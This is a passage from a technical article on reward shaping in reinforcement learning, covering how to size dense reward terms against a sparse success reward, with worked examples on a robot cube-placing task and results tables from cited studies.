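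Without added terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both forms also corrected this fault. The main rewards were already dense, though, so the study provides little evidence about adding potential-based terms to a sparse success reward.

### Novelty bonuses and arbitrary advice

Some useful dense terms don't depend on the state alone. A novelty bonus, for example, rewards an agent for visiting places it has seldom been, so the bonus for a given place shrinks with each visit. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for converting such bonuses into a potential-based form. The agent receives each bonus as usual, and the method subtracts it on the last timestep, scaled up to offset discounting. The proof requires that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions.

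A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this and several variants in a small maze where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 timesteps. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each visit to a square gave a bonus that shrank each time the agent returned to it in the same episode. In some versions, the researchers also subtracted the average bonus, so that the bonus at a typical timestep was about zero. The table gives results from the setting with the largest bonus and γ = 0.995.

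| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | Did not converge | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus repaid at the end | Did not converge | 635 |
| Bonus minus average, repaid at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Bonus minus average, repaid after 10 timesteps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Bonus minus average, repaid after 1 timestep | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

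With the ordinary bonus, the agent delayed reaching the goal to collect more novelty bonuses. All four versions that later subtract the bonuses have the same optimal policies as the success reward alone, but one of them never learned the task. The researchers suggest that when every bonus is positive and all are subtracted together at the end of an episode, the agent learns to treat that ending as bad. Discounting makes the subtraction larger, so if an episode lasts all 640 timesteps, a bonus from the first timestep is subtracted at about 25 times its original size.

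Cancelling the bonuses sooner avoids these large deductions, but the agent may also learn sooner that the bonuses don't increase its long-run reward. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, an ordinary bonus distorted the task less. Training with it converged after 1.46 million steps, slightly faster than the version that subtracts the average and cancels the bonuses at the end, which took 1.67 million.

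Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a more general conversion, which learns a potential during training from any reward an adviser proposes. They claimed that it preserved the optimal policy, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it can change which action looks best, and the proof corrected for this only at the first timestep. An agent using the method on a 2 × 2 grid, with advice to move away from the goal, failed to learn the optimal policy.

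Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the optimal policy, but with this correction even good advice slowed learning. Because the potential kept changing during training, the latest correction could be larger than the reward it was meant to cancel, and so discourage the advised action.

They therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the task's reward and another from the advice, and uses both to choose its actions. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero over a set number of episodes, after which the agent uses only the values from the task's reward. This sped up learning with good advice on the 20 × 20 grid and in pole balancing, and the agent also recovered from bad advice on the small grid. The designer still has to decide how long to use the advice. On the small grid, the best choice was 50 episodes for good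 advice and 5 for bad advice, so the designer needs some idea of how good the advice is before training starts.

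## Choosing the coefficient so that success pays more

Many useful dense terms aren't potential-based, so one policy can collect more from them than another. The coefficient then determines whether success still earns the most. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which attempt earns more. For any such term, the designer can calculate how large the rewards can be before a failed attempt could earn as much as a successful one.

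### The worst success and the best failure

The calculation needs only one requirement. The success with the lowest return must still return more than the failure with the highest return.

In the cube task without discounting, the worst success earns R = 1 and nothing from the dense term. The best failure has a closeness of 1 on all 200 timesteps. No real arm could manage this, but no failure can earn more. The requirement is therefore

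R > c·H, or c < R/H = 1/200 = 0.005

If d runs from −1 to 1, the worst success can lose c·H along the way while the best failure gains c·H. The limit halves:

R − c·H > c·H, or c < R/(2H) = 0.0025

The limit depends only on the width of the term's range. If the term runs from −1 to 0, the worst success loses 200c while a failure that ends the episode immediately loses almost nothing, so the limit is the same as for a term that runs from 0 to 1.

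Discounting lowers the limit on c because dense rewards can arrive early and success can arrive late. With γ = 0.99, success on the last timestep returns 0.99¹⁹⁹ = 0.135. A closeness of 1 throughout the episode returns 86.6c, so c must be below 0.135/86.6, or about 0.0016.

A dense term can have a larger coefficient if it gives reward less often. Suppose the arm earns c the first time it reaches each of five milestones. The failed episode with the highest return reaches all five early and earns 5c, so c can be up to about 0.027. If the arm earns reward only for bringing the cube closer than ever before, its total dense reward is at most c, so c can be up to about 0.135.

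| Dense term | Largest difference in dense total, γ = 1 | Limit on c, γ = 1 | Limit on c, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every timestep, from 0 to 1 | 200c | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| On every timestep, from −1 to 1 | 400c | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Five milestones, once each | 5c | 0.2 | 0.027 |
| New best closeness | c | 1 | 0.135 |
| Potential-based, with zero at every ending | 0 | None | None |

At these limits, the best failure earns the same total of 0.135 from closeness, milestones or new bests. The three forms differ in how soon the reward follows the movement. Suppose the arm moves the cube from a closeness of 0.5 to 0.6 for the first time. With the new-best rule at c = 0.135, it earns 0.0135 immediately. With the closeness reward at c = 0.0016, the same movement adds only 0.00016 per timestep. This comes to about 0.010 after discounting if the cube stays there for 100 timesteps, but less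 if the arm drops it sooner.

### When success is uncertain

The requirement compares finished attempts, but an agent has to choose a policy without knowing how each attempt will turn out. A policy that always fails can therefore have a higher expected return than one that sometimes succeeds.

Suppose there is no discounting and c = 0.004, below the limit of 0.005. Every success then returns at least 1 and every failure at most 0.8. The arm can grip the cube in two ways. A grip from above never slips, but the fingers block the shelf, so the arm can only hold the cube beside the shelf. A grip from the side lets the arm place the cube, but in 70% of attempts the cube immediately slips and falls to the floor, which ends the episode.

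With the grip from above, the arm takes 60 timesteps to approach the shelf and holds the cube at a closeness of 0.9 for the other 140. It earns 0.12 during the approach and 0.504 while holding the cube there, for a total of 0.624. With the grip from the side, its expected return is at most about 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.49, and it reaches that only by delaying success until the last timestep. The grip from above therefore has the higher expected return, although it never succeeds and the grip from the side succeeds 30% of the time.

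A different calculation limits this loss. For any policy π, let P(π) be its probability of success and D(π) its expected dense return, including the coefficient. Without discounting, the combined return is R·P(π) + D(π). Suppose D differs between any two policies by at most B. Let π\* be the policy with the highest combined return and π′ the policy with the highest probability of success. Then

R·P(π\*) + D(π\*) ≥ R·P(π′) + D(π′)

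P(π′) − P(π\*) ≤ (D(π\*) − D(π′))/R ≤ B/R

The first line holds because π\* has the highest combined return, and rearranging it gives the second. If B is 0.1R, π\* succeeds at most 10 percentage points less often than the most reliable policy available.

This is why it isn't enough for success to earn more reward than failure. The limit c < R/H guarantees only that B is less than R, so the loss could be up to 100 points. In the example with two grips, B is at most 0.8, so the loss can be at most 80 points, and it is actually 30.

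To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the designer can divide each limit in the γ = 1 column by 10, which lowers the limit for closeness to 0.0005 and the limit for each milestone to 0.02. If every attempt starts from the same state, a potential-based term has B = 0 and causes no loss.

The bound applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find. If training stops at a policy whose combined return is e below the best, the loss is at most (B + e)/R by the same argument.

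With discounting, the bound applies to the average discounted success reward instead of the success rate. These can rank policies differently even when c = 0. A policy that places the cube on the 50th timestep in 90% of attempts has an average return of 0.55, while one that always places it on the 100th has a return of 0.37. The faster policy earns more from the success reward alone, even though it fails more often.

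### Limiting each bonus by counting subtasks

ELLA (2021) uses a limit of this kind to train agents to follow written instructions. It was tested in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent might have to put a red ball next to a blue box. One classifier detects when the agent completes a simpler instruction, such as going to the red ball. A second learns which simple instructions help with the full task from those the agent completed during successful attempts.

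In ELLA, the agent receives a bonus λ for each relevant subtask, at most once per episode. When the agent completes the full task, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, so a successful episode has the same return as under the sparse reward.

Failed attempts keep their bonuses, because ELLA's developers expected that subtracting them there too would weaken the help with exploration. They limited the size of the bonus instead:

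λ < γ^H·r_H / (number of subtasks)

Here r_H is the success reward on the last allowed timestep. The calculation is the same as for the five milestones, except for one extra timestep of discounting.

The developers compared bonus sizes on a task with H = 128 and 36 possible subtasks. The success reward fell from 20 for an immediate success to 2 for success on the last timestep. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives 0.276 × 2/36, or about 0.015, which matches the value they reported.

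They then used what they knew about the task to allow larger bonuses. If the best policy finishes within 100 timesteps, the success that must outweigh the bonuses comes earlier and earns more reward, so they set λ to 0.05. If it finishes within 40, they set λ to 0.25.

The developers tested all three values, along with 0, 3, 5 and 10. A bonus of 0.015, the value with the strictest guarantee, had little effect on learning speed. Bonuses of 0.25 and 0.5 helped, and the developers used one or the other in their main experiments, depending on the task. The largest bonuses made training unstable because they drew the agent away from the full task. The developers showed the variation between random seeds only for the run without bonuses, so small differences between the other runs may not mean much.

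The larger bonus gives a weaker guarantee. A failure earns less than an attempt by the best policy, but it can still earn more than a slow success. At λ = 0.25, a success on the 100th timestep returns about 2.2 after discounting, and a failure that collects ten early bonuses can return more. This matters most at the start of training, when the agent is slow and the second classifier still labels every subtask as relevant. ELLA's rule also compares individual attempts, so it doesn't limit the loss when success is uncertain.

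### Calculating the success reward from the dense terms

A designer can also leave the dense terms alone and calculate a success reward that exceeds them. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, did this in a system called ARCHIE. The language model GPT-4 reads a description of a task and writes code for the dense terms and the success test. Nobody checks in advance whether the terms have sensible sizes, so ARCHIE sets the success reward to

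10·T·max(S, 1)

T is the largest number of timesteps in an episode, which is H in the cube task. S is the sum of the positive dense terms on the timestep when the agent succeeds.

The formula relies on each positive term being at least as large at success as on any earlier timestep. If this holds, no timestep's dense reward exceeds S, so the dense rewards over an episode total at most T·S, and the success reward is at least ten times that bound.

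The assumption fails when success requires the agent to stop doing something that earned a reward. In the cube task, suppose GPT-4 writes a bonus of 20 for every timestep on which the gripper touches the cube, plus closeness with c = 1. The gripper has to let go before the attempt counts as a success, so S includes only the closeness of 1. The success reward is 10 × 200 × 1 = 2,000. Holding the cube at a closeness of 0.9 for the last 140 timesteps earns 140 × 20.9 = 2,926, ignoring discounting. With a contact bonus of 10, holding would earn 1,526, which is less than the success reward. The factor of ten protects against moderate violations of the assumption, but not large ones.

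The formula also makes the success reward depend on how the agent finishes. If S is 4 for one method and 2 for another, success with the first earns twice as much. The first method could then succeed in only 60% of attempts and still have a higher expected success reward than the second, even if the second always succeeded.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. Turcato and colleagues' proof sums undiscounted rewards, but they trained with γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000. With these values, success on the last timestep is worth only about 0.44·S at the start of the episode, while a dense reward of S on every timestep is worth almost 100·S. Success is certain to outweigh the dense total only if it comes within about the first 460 timesteps. An agent that can succeed immediately still has a strong incentive to do so, since success is worth at least 10,000·S and waiting can add at most about 100·S.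 The formula is therefore better at preventing the agent from lingering near the goal than at ensuring that a distant success is worth pursuing.

The code in the paper's appendix differs from the formula because it replaces S with 1 only when S is zero, so a small positive S shrinks the success reward. If S is 0.01 at success, the formula gives 10·T and the code gives 0.1·T. This does no harm while the assumption holds, because the dense rewards are then equally small. But suppose the arm receives 1 per timestep for touching the cube and S falls to 0.01 once the arm lets go. In the cube task, the code would give a reward of 20 for success, while holding the cube for another 140 timesteps would give at least 140.

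ARCHIE still worked well in simulation. For each of three simple two-dimensional tasks, Turcato and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten reward functions with ARCHIE's structure and ten without it, then trained ten agents on each function. The agents trained with ARCHIE's structure solved all three tasks consistently, while the others were much less consistent. On ten tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, agents trained with ARCHIE's rewards had high success rates on most tasks, while those trained with a reward based only on distance solved few. These comparisons tested the whole structure, including the separate success test, so they don't show how much the factor of 10·T contributed.

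### A fixed success bonus and an adjustable one

Automatic reward design makes a fixed R risky because the size of the dense terms can change with every new reward function. Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Text2Touch*, where they trained a simulated robot hand to rotate an object without dropping it. They built on Eureka, a system in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it using the training results. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to each reward function. Field, Yang and colleagues argued that a single bonus can't suit dense rewards of widely different sizes, so they gave the model the success bonus and a penalty for ending the episode early as variables it could multiply by any number.

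Each of five language models generated 100 reward functions from each of two prompts. The original prompt gave only a generic template, while the detailed prompt listed all 70-plus variables the model could use. The table gives the solve rate, the share of episodes that scored above 1.

| Language model | Fixed bonus, either prompt | Adjustable bonus, original prompt | Adjustable bonus, detailed prompt |
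|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 16% | 16% |

No model solved the task with a fixed bonus. An adjustable bonus was enough for two models, but the other three also needed the detailed prompt. With both changes, the best policies rotated the object more than five full turns per episode, compared with less than a fifth of a turn with a fixed bonus.

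The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the success bonus's size, because in the adjustable version the models also controlled the penalty and were told that both terms existed. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 raised the multiplier on the success bonus from 25 to 35 after receiving the training results, and also revised several other terms. In the next run, the success term averaged 2.01, compared with 0.78 for the next largest term.

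A model that adjusts a multiplier after each run is still using trial and error. It could also calculate the largest dense total for each new function and set the multiplier above it.

### Lowering c or raising R

The ranking of policies depends only on the ratio of c to R. R = 1 with c = 0.001 gives the same ranking as R = 1,000 with c = 1, because every return in the second case is exactly 1,000 times larger. Training can still proceed differently under the two settings.

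Many algorithms train a network to predict returns by minimizing squared error. If the network's predictions start near zero, making returns 1,000 times larger makes the first updates about 1,000 times larger too. A learning rate that works for returns near 1 may then make training unstable, especially if the agent rarely succeeds and each success produces a large prediction error.

Some algorithms cancel any factor that multiplies every reward, at least in updates to the policy. *SimpleVLA-RL* does this by dividing the advantages by their spread. Other algorithms depend on the scale of the rewards. Soft actor-critic, which ARCHIE uses, adds a bonus for choosing actions at random. If that bonus stays the same while every reward grows a thousandfold, the agent has much less incentive to explore. Turcato and colleagues had the algorithm adjust the weight of this bonus during training.

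Raising R may also have no effect. If the training code clips each reward to between −1 and 1, a success reward of 1,000 becomes 1 while a dense reward of 1 stays at 1, so the agent trains with a ratio of 1 to 1 instead of the intended 1,000 to 1.

Turcato and colleagues trained an agent to reach a point on a plane, with a reward equal to a constant bonus minus the distance to the point. The agent learned worse with a bonus of 10 than with a bonus of 1. They explain that the larger bonus makes the rewards at different positions differ very little relative to their size. If reaching the point ended the episode, the bonus would also have rewarded the agent for staying away, so the scale of the rewards may not fully explain the result.

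The designer can therefore choose the ratio first and then multiply the whole reward by whatever number suits the algorithm. ELLA suggests this when the bonuses are too small for the agent to learn from. This makes a small bonus larger in absolute terms, but it doesn't help the bonus stand out from variation in the success reward, which grows by the same factor.

### Giving success strict priority

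A weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between success and dense reward. With a success reward of R = 1, one percentage point of success is worth 0.01 of dense return. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and collects 0.02 in dense reward, while another succeeds 89.5% of the time and collects 0.08. Their combined returns are 0.92 and 0.975, so the less reliable policy scores higher.

A designer who doesn't want to trade success for dense reward can rank policies by their probability of success and use the dense return only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The 90% policy then ranks higher, however much dense reward the other collects.

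The order also suits an untrained agent. While every policy it tries has a success rate of zero, the dense return alone determines their ranking. Once the agent finds a policy that sometimes succeeds, that policy ranks above all those that never do.

A weighted sum can reproduce this ranking if any two unequal success probabilities differ by at least some gap g. Any R above B/g is then large enough, because the added reward from the smallest possible gain in success probability exceeds the largest possible difference in dense return. But the designer rarely knows g, and there may be no smallest gap if the agent can vary its success probability continuously.

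Strict priority is hard to apply during training because success rates can only be estimated. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from 89.5% takes about 30,000 attempts with each policy. With fewer attempts, chance can decide which policy ranks higher. The dense return would almost never matter, because it only breaks ties and two estimates are rarely exactly equal.

The usual remedy is to treat nearly equal values as ties. An algorithm can estimate the success and dense returns separately, find the actions whose estimated probability of success is close to the best, and choose among them by estimated dense return. The small losses in the probability of success can add up over an episode. If each action may lower it by 0.1 percentage points, 200 actions could lower it by as much as 20 points, twice the loss that a weighted sum with B = 0.1R allows.

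A weighted sum is therefore often more practical for training. The designer can still apply strict priority when choosing between trained policies, by comparing their success rates first and other measures only when the rates are too close to tell apart.

### When the worst-case limit is too strict

The limit of 0.0016 for the cube task assumes that a failed attempt earns more reward than any arm could collect, since the cube would have to start beside the shelf to earn that much. It also assumes that a successful arm waits until the last timestep, which a skilled arm would not do.

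A more realistic comparison starts when the arm has the cube at the shelf and can place it immediately. Waiting for one more timestep earns at most c on that timestep, while delaying the success reward by one timestep costs (1 − γ)·R. After allowing for discounting, waiting doesn't pay if

c < (1 − γ)·R/γ = 0.0101

This limit is more than six times higher than the worst-case one, and it doesn't change with the maximum episode length. If the designer doubles that length to 400 timesteps, the worst-case limit falls from 0.0016 to 0.00018, mostly because a success on the 400th timestep is worth so little. A skilled arm that places the cube on the 60th timestep finishes long before then.

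The higher limit assumes that the arm can place the cube reliably. If only one attempt in ten succeeds and a failed attempt ends the episode, the limit falls to about 0.001, below the worst-case figure.

The worst-case limit is also too strict when the arm can't succeed without collecting all the dense reward. If it must pass all five milestones before it can place the cube, a successful episode includes at least as much milestone reward as any failed one. Without discounting, success then has the higher return however large the milestone rewards are.

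If the success reward continues on every timestep after success, a much larger dense reward can be safe. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) analyses rewards of this kind and puts the limit on the discount factor instead of the coefficient. Suppose the agent earns 1 on every timestep in the goal region and at most Δ elsewhere. In the worst case, it earns nothing on the way to the goal and then earns 1 per timestep indefinitely, while the alternative is to stay where it is and earn Δ indefinitely. If the agent first earns the full reward on timestep t₀, going to the goal is better when

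γ^(t₀−1) > Δ, or γ > Δ^(1/(t₀−1))

With t₀ = 60 and Δ = 0.5, γ must be above 0.988, so 0.99 is enough. With Δ = 0.9, γ must be above 0.998. The paper shows that this limit also loosens when the designer knows more about the dense reward. If the reward rises in steps along the route to the goal, the width of a step replaces t₀ in the formula. If it rises on every timestep, the lower limit on γ falls to zero.

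Each looser limit assumes something about what the agent can do, so the designer should write that assumption down and check it when the task changes. The worst-case limit is better when a program writes the rewards or when nobody can list the likely failures. For the cube task, a designer whose starting policy already places the cube reliably could use a coefficient just below 0.01. A designer who starts with an untrained arm and wants to lose at most 10 percentage points of success rate would need a coefficient of 0.0005, or could switch to milestones and reward each one with 0.02.

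## Keeping a small dense term strong enough to teach

A coefficient that is safe in the worst case may be too small for the arm to learn from. Suppose the designer chooses c = 0.0005, and the arm moves the cube from a closeness of 0.5 to 0.6, where the cube stays for 100 timesteps. The movement adds about 0.003 to the return, but a single estimate of its advantage might be off by 0.05 because of chance events later in the attempt and errors in the agent's predictions. The arm must then try this movement and an alternative about 2,000 times each to detect the difference reliably. With c = 0.01, about five tries of each are enough, because the number of tries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the coefficient.

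ELLA reports this problem for the bonus with the strictest guarantee, which had little effect on learning speed. But a small coefficient doesn't always produce a small training update, because most training code rescales rewards.

### How a reward reaches the training update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, uses a second neural network, the value network, to predict the return from each state. The estimated advantage of an action is roughly the return that followed it minus this prediction.

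Even perfect predictions leave a lot of noise once the arm sometimes succeeds. If 10% of attempts from a certain state succeed and success is worth 1, returns from that state have a standard deviation of 0.3, about a hundred times the 0.003 in the example above. Before the first success, this noise is absent, but an untrained network's predictions are partly random. At c = 0.0005, the arm's dense return can't exceed 0.043, so a prediction error of 0.05 is larger than any dense return the arm could earn.

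Many implementations also divide every reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. This keeps the ratio of c to R the same at any moment, but the divisor changes during training. If every attempt so far has failed and the estimate is 0.005, the code multiplies each reward by 200. A first success with a reward of 1 then counts as 200 until the estimate adjusts, which can destabilize the value network. Clipping the scaled rewards limits the jump, but it also shrinks the success reward relative to the dense term.

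Scaling the two rewards separately changes their ratio. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 61 Atari games, using the game's score as the task reward and adding a novelty bonus. A run with the bonus had only a 49% chance of outscoring a run without it. Results improved slightly when they normalized the score by its running mean and standard deviation, especially in games where the bonus had done harm. This is probably because some games award points in ones and others in thousands, so the same coefficient on the bonus has very different effects.

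### When normalization cancels the coefficient

The last rescaling step applies to the advantages. Many algorithms subtract the average of a batch or group and divide by its standard deviation. The table shows the result for three groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Returns | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, four earn a dense reward | 0.01 (four), 0 (four) | +1, −1 |
| One succeeds, no dense reward | 1 (one), 0 (seven) | +2.65, −0.38 |
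| One succeeds, four failures earn a dense reward | 1 (one), 0.01 (four), 0 (three) | +2.65, −0.36, −0.40 |

In the first group, a difference of 0.01 in return becomes a difference of 2 in advantage. In the third, the same 0.01 becomes 0.03 and hardly counts. When every attempt fails, the returns consist only of the dense term, and the coefficient cancels:

(c·d − c·average of d) / (c·spread of d) = (d − average of d) / (spread of d)

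Here d is an attempt's total dense reward before scaling by the coefficient c. Cutting c from 0.01 to 0.0001 would leave the advantages in the first group at +1 and −1. A smaller c can shrink the advantages only because most code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001, a difference in return of 0.0001 gives advantages of about ±0.33.

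This can help an arm that rarely succeeds. At one success in 10,000 attempts, almost every group contains only failures, so the dense term determines nearly every update at full strength, however small c is. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain only failures, so the dense term's influence fades as the arm improves, without any change to c. A coefficient that looks far too small may still be enough.

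Normalization does harm when the failures with the highest dense reward don't lead towards success. Limiting c can guarantee that placing the cube earns more than hovering, but an arm that has never placed the cube has no success to compare with hovering. Normalization then reinforces hovering as strongly at c = 0.0001 as at c = 0.1. If the arm becomes so consistent that it stops letting go of the cube, it may never earn the larger reward. When differences in the dense term are only sensor noise, normalization amplifies that noise too.

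The coefficient can also cancel once the arm is skilled. At a 95% success rate, about 66% of groups contain only successes. In these groups, without discounting, every attempt receives the same R, so the dense term alone determines the advantages. If the dense term is closeness, the attempts that hovered longest before placing the cube get the highest advantages.

One fix is to discard any group in which all attempts have the same outcome, as Li and colleagues did when training robots on success alone. This prevents training on the dense term by itself, but it also removes the dense term's help before the first success. Another fix is to subtract the average without dividing by the spread, which gives advantages of ±0.005 in the first group. But the Adam optimizer divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a long run of small advantages can still produce updates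 of normal size.

A designer can also compute and normalize advantages separately for the success reward and the dense term, then multiply the dense advantages by a coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, the dense advantages in the first group would be ±0.1. They would be similar in size in a group with a success, where the success gets about +2.6. This coefficient scales normalized advantages rather than returns, so the earlier limits on c don't apply.

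### Fading the dense term out

Instead of looking for one coefficient that is both safe and strong, a designer can start with a larger one and lower it to zero. On a linear schedule, the coefficient after k updates is

c(k) = c₀·(1 − k/K)

until update K, after which training continues with the success reward alone. The starting value c₀ can exceed the worst-case limit because the final policy trains under a different reward.

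Chen and colleagues tested fading their novelty bonus linearly. Fading did better than the original constant bonus overall, but not in the games where that bonus had helped. In those games, the average score was 384 with fading and 427 with a constant bonus and the same normalization. The confidence intervals ran from about 85 to at least 750, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Normalizing advantages can make the dense term disappear abruptly even when its coefficient c is lowered gradually. If every attempt in a group fails, lowering c from 0.01 to 0.001 doesn't change the advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels c. The dense term therefore keeps its full strength in that group until c is almost zero.

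Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, abruptly removed a potential-based term after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. In a reaching task with a simulated UR5 robot arm, agents that kept the term throughout scored 64.2 on average. Agents that lost it at any of these points scored 0, as did agents that never had it. In a lunar landing game, removing the term made little difference, with average scores of 131 to 142 compared with 140 for keeping it. Agents trained on the sparse reward alone also learned that game, scoring 142.5.

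These results don't rule out fading the dense term more slowly or later. They suggest that the designer should wait until the policy succeeds often enough to learn from the success reward. For the cube task, the designer could hold c at 0.01 until the arm places the cube in 20% of attempts, then lower c in steps, going back a step if the success rate drops.

Changing the coefficient also makes some of what the agent has learned outdated. The value network still predicts dense rewards that the arm no longer receives, and an algorithm that reuses stored experience may train on old rewards. Park and colleagues' algorithm, for example, stores each reward with any dense term already added. Storing the success reward and dense term separately would let the code recalculate the sum with the current coefficient. Bahrpeyma (2026) writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement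 Learning* that the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stably the agent learns is unresolved.

### Habits that outlast the dense term

A behaviour can persist after the reward that trained it is removed. Suppose a large coefficient c has taught the arm to hover, and it now places the cube in only one attempt in 10,000. When c reaches zero, hovering earns nothing, but neither does any other failure. The arm then gets no reward signal to change its behaviour until it happens to place the cube, which may take as long as it would for an untrained arm. If it still places the cube once in 20 attempts, the success reward soon reinforces letting go.

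Park and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated playroom maze. When they switched from dense to sparse rewards, most of the convergence in the agents' internal representations had already happened, and the sparse phase changed little. They attribute this to a bias from the initial dense rewards.

Some learned habits, such as carrying the cube to the shelf, are useful and should be kept. The designer can reduce the risk from harmful ones by choosing c₀ small enough that they never earn more reward than success does. In the cube task, placing earns more than hovering at closeness 0.9 if c is below about 0.015, so a fade could start at 0.01, which is 20 times the cautious value of 0.0005. Keeping the policy's actions fairly random during the fade also helps, because the arm keeps trying to let go.

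### Starting sparse and adding the dense term later

Park and colleagues' main proposal reverses the order. The agent first trains on the sparse reward, then receives a potential-based term that rises as the agent approaches the goal. The table compares average scores from at least six runs per setting.

| Reward | Lunar landing | Cart-pole | UR5 arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 142.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
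| Dense throughout | 139.7 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Dense term added after 1/12 of training | 138.7 | 3.2 | 65.5 |
| Dense term added after 1/6 | 63.4 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Dense term added after 1/4 | 168.9 | 5.3 | 94.2 |

The best timing beat both constant rewards on each task, but it differed between tasks, and a poor choice could hurt results. Adding the term after a sixth of training gave the best average on cart-pole and the worst on lunar landing, where runs with that timing also varied enormously. The researchers set the timing by hand and left automatic timing to future work. The comparison also gives the schedules an advantage, because it takes the best of three schedules but tries only one set of settings for each constant reward.

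Early successes are unlikely to explain the benefit on the UR5 task, since agents trained on the sparse reward alone scored 0. Park and colleagues suggest that agents explore more widely without a dense term and so start the second phase with better network weights. In the playroom maze, agents that started with sparse rewards did take more varied paths. But in the cube task, an arm that never touches the cube may gain little from training longer without a dense term.

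### Training one policy on each reward

A designer can avoid mixing the rewards by training two policies. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trained a main policy on the sparse task reward and an auxiliary policy on shaped rewards in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The auxiliary policy chose 95% of the actions at first, and its share then fell steadily to zero. Both policies learned from the same games, with a correction for actions the other policy had chosen.

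The table gives average task rewards over ten runs for two of the tasks. In the first, the agent earned 1 for each combat unit it produced. In the second, it earned 1 for winning a match, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The slow handover took 9 million timesteps in total, and the fast one took 1.8 million.

| Training method | Combat units | Match outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
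| Shaped reward only | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Two policies, slow handover | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Slow handover, skipping updates without reward | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Two policies, fast handover | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Fast handover, skipping updates without reward | 9.48 | −0.05 |

The main policy never received a shaped reward, so no coefficient could make hovering or its equivalent more rewarding than the task. But it could still pick up habits from agents that were trained on one. Those agents harvested all the available resources before producing any combat units, probably because harvesting rewards were easier to get. The main policy did the same after a slow handover, but after a fast one with skipped updates, it harvested and produced units at the same time, finishing three units by game step 890 instead of 1,410. The total number of units was nearly the same, so the difference didn't show in the score.

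A fast handover wasn't enough for the harder task of winning matches. The designer therefore has to give the agent enough guidance to find the reward while leaving it enough independence to find a better method, much as with a fading schedule.

Huang and Ontañón introduced the skipped updates because many games without reward seemed to make the main policy settle too early on a narrow set of actions. Advantage normalization may contribute. If every reward in a batch is zero, the estimated advantages contain only the value network's errors, and dividing by their standard deviation gives those errors as much influence as real differences would have. Skipping such batches helped in some settings and hurt in others, and Huang and Ontañón call the results inconclusive.

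### Learning the weights

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, replaced the fixed coefficient with a learned weight for each state and action. The reward becomes

r + z(s, a)·f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is the dense term and z is the weight. Training alternates between two steps. The policy first learns from the combined reward. The algorithm then estimates how a change in the weights would have changed the policy, and adjusts them in the direction that increases the task reward. If following the dense term in a certain state makes the policy better at the task, its weight there rises.

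The researchers tested this on a pole-balancing task with a reward of −1 for letting the pole fall. The helpful dense term rewarded the correct push, as in Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiment. In one version of the task, two of their three algorithms raised the term's average weight from 1, one to about 1.5 and the other to about 1.8. When the researchers reversed the term so that it penalized the correct push, the weights became negative, which turned the penalty back into a reward. In the continuous-action version, those two algorithms kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 timesteps with the reversed term. Simply adding the harmful term gave poor results throughout.

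A single learned weight worked better and faster than a separate weight for every state when the dense term was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights did better when the term was helpful in some states and harmful in others.

The method can evaluate the weights only if the task reward varies between attempts. In pole balancing it varies from the start, because an untrained agent drops the pole sooner in some attempts than in others. In the cube task, every early attempt earns a task reward of zero whatever the weights are, so there is no basis for raising or lowering them. A designer would still need to choose a starting weight that helps the agent reach its first successes.

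### Requiring the task return to hold up

Constrained methods use the dense term but require the policy to do at least as well on the task as a separate reference policy. Roy's thesis also investigates constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour, but finds no universal solution to reward design.

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains the reference policy on the task reward alone. The main policy learns from

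(1 + α)·(task reward) + (dense reward)

where α is a number that can't be negative. If the main policy falls behind the reference on the task, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it pulls ahead, α falls.

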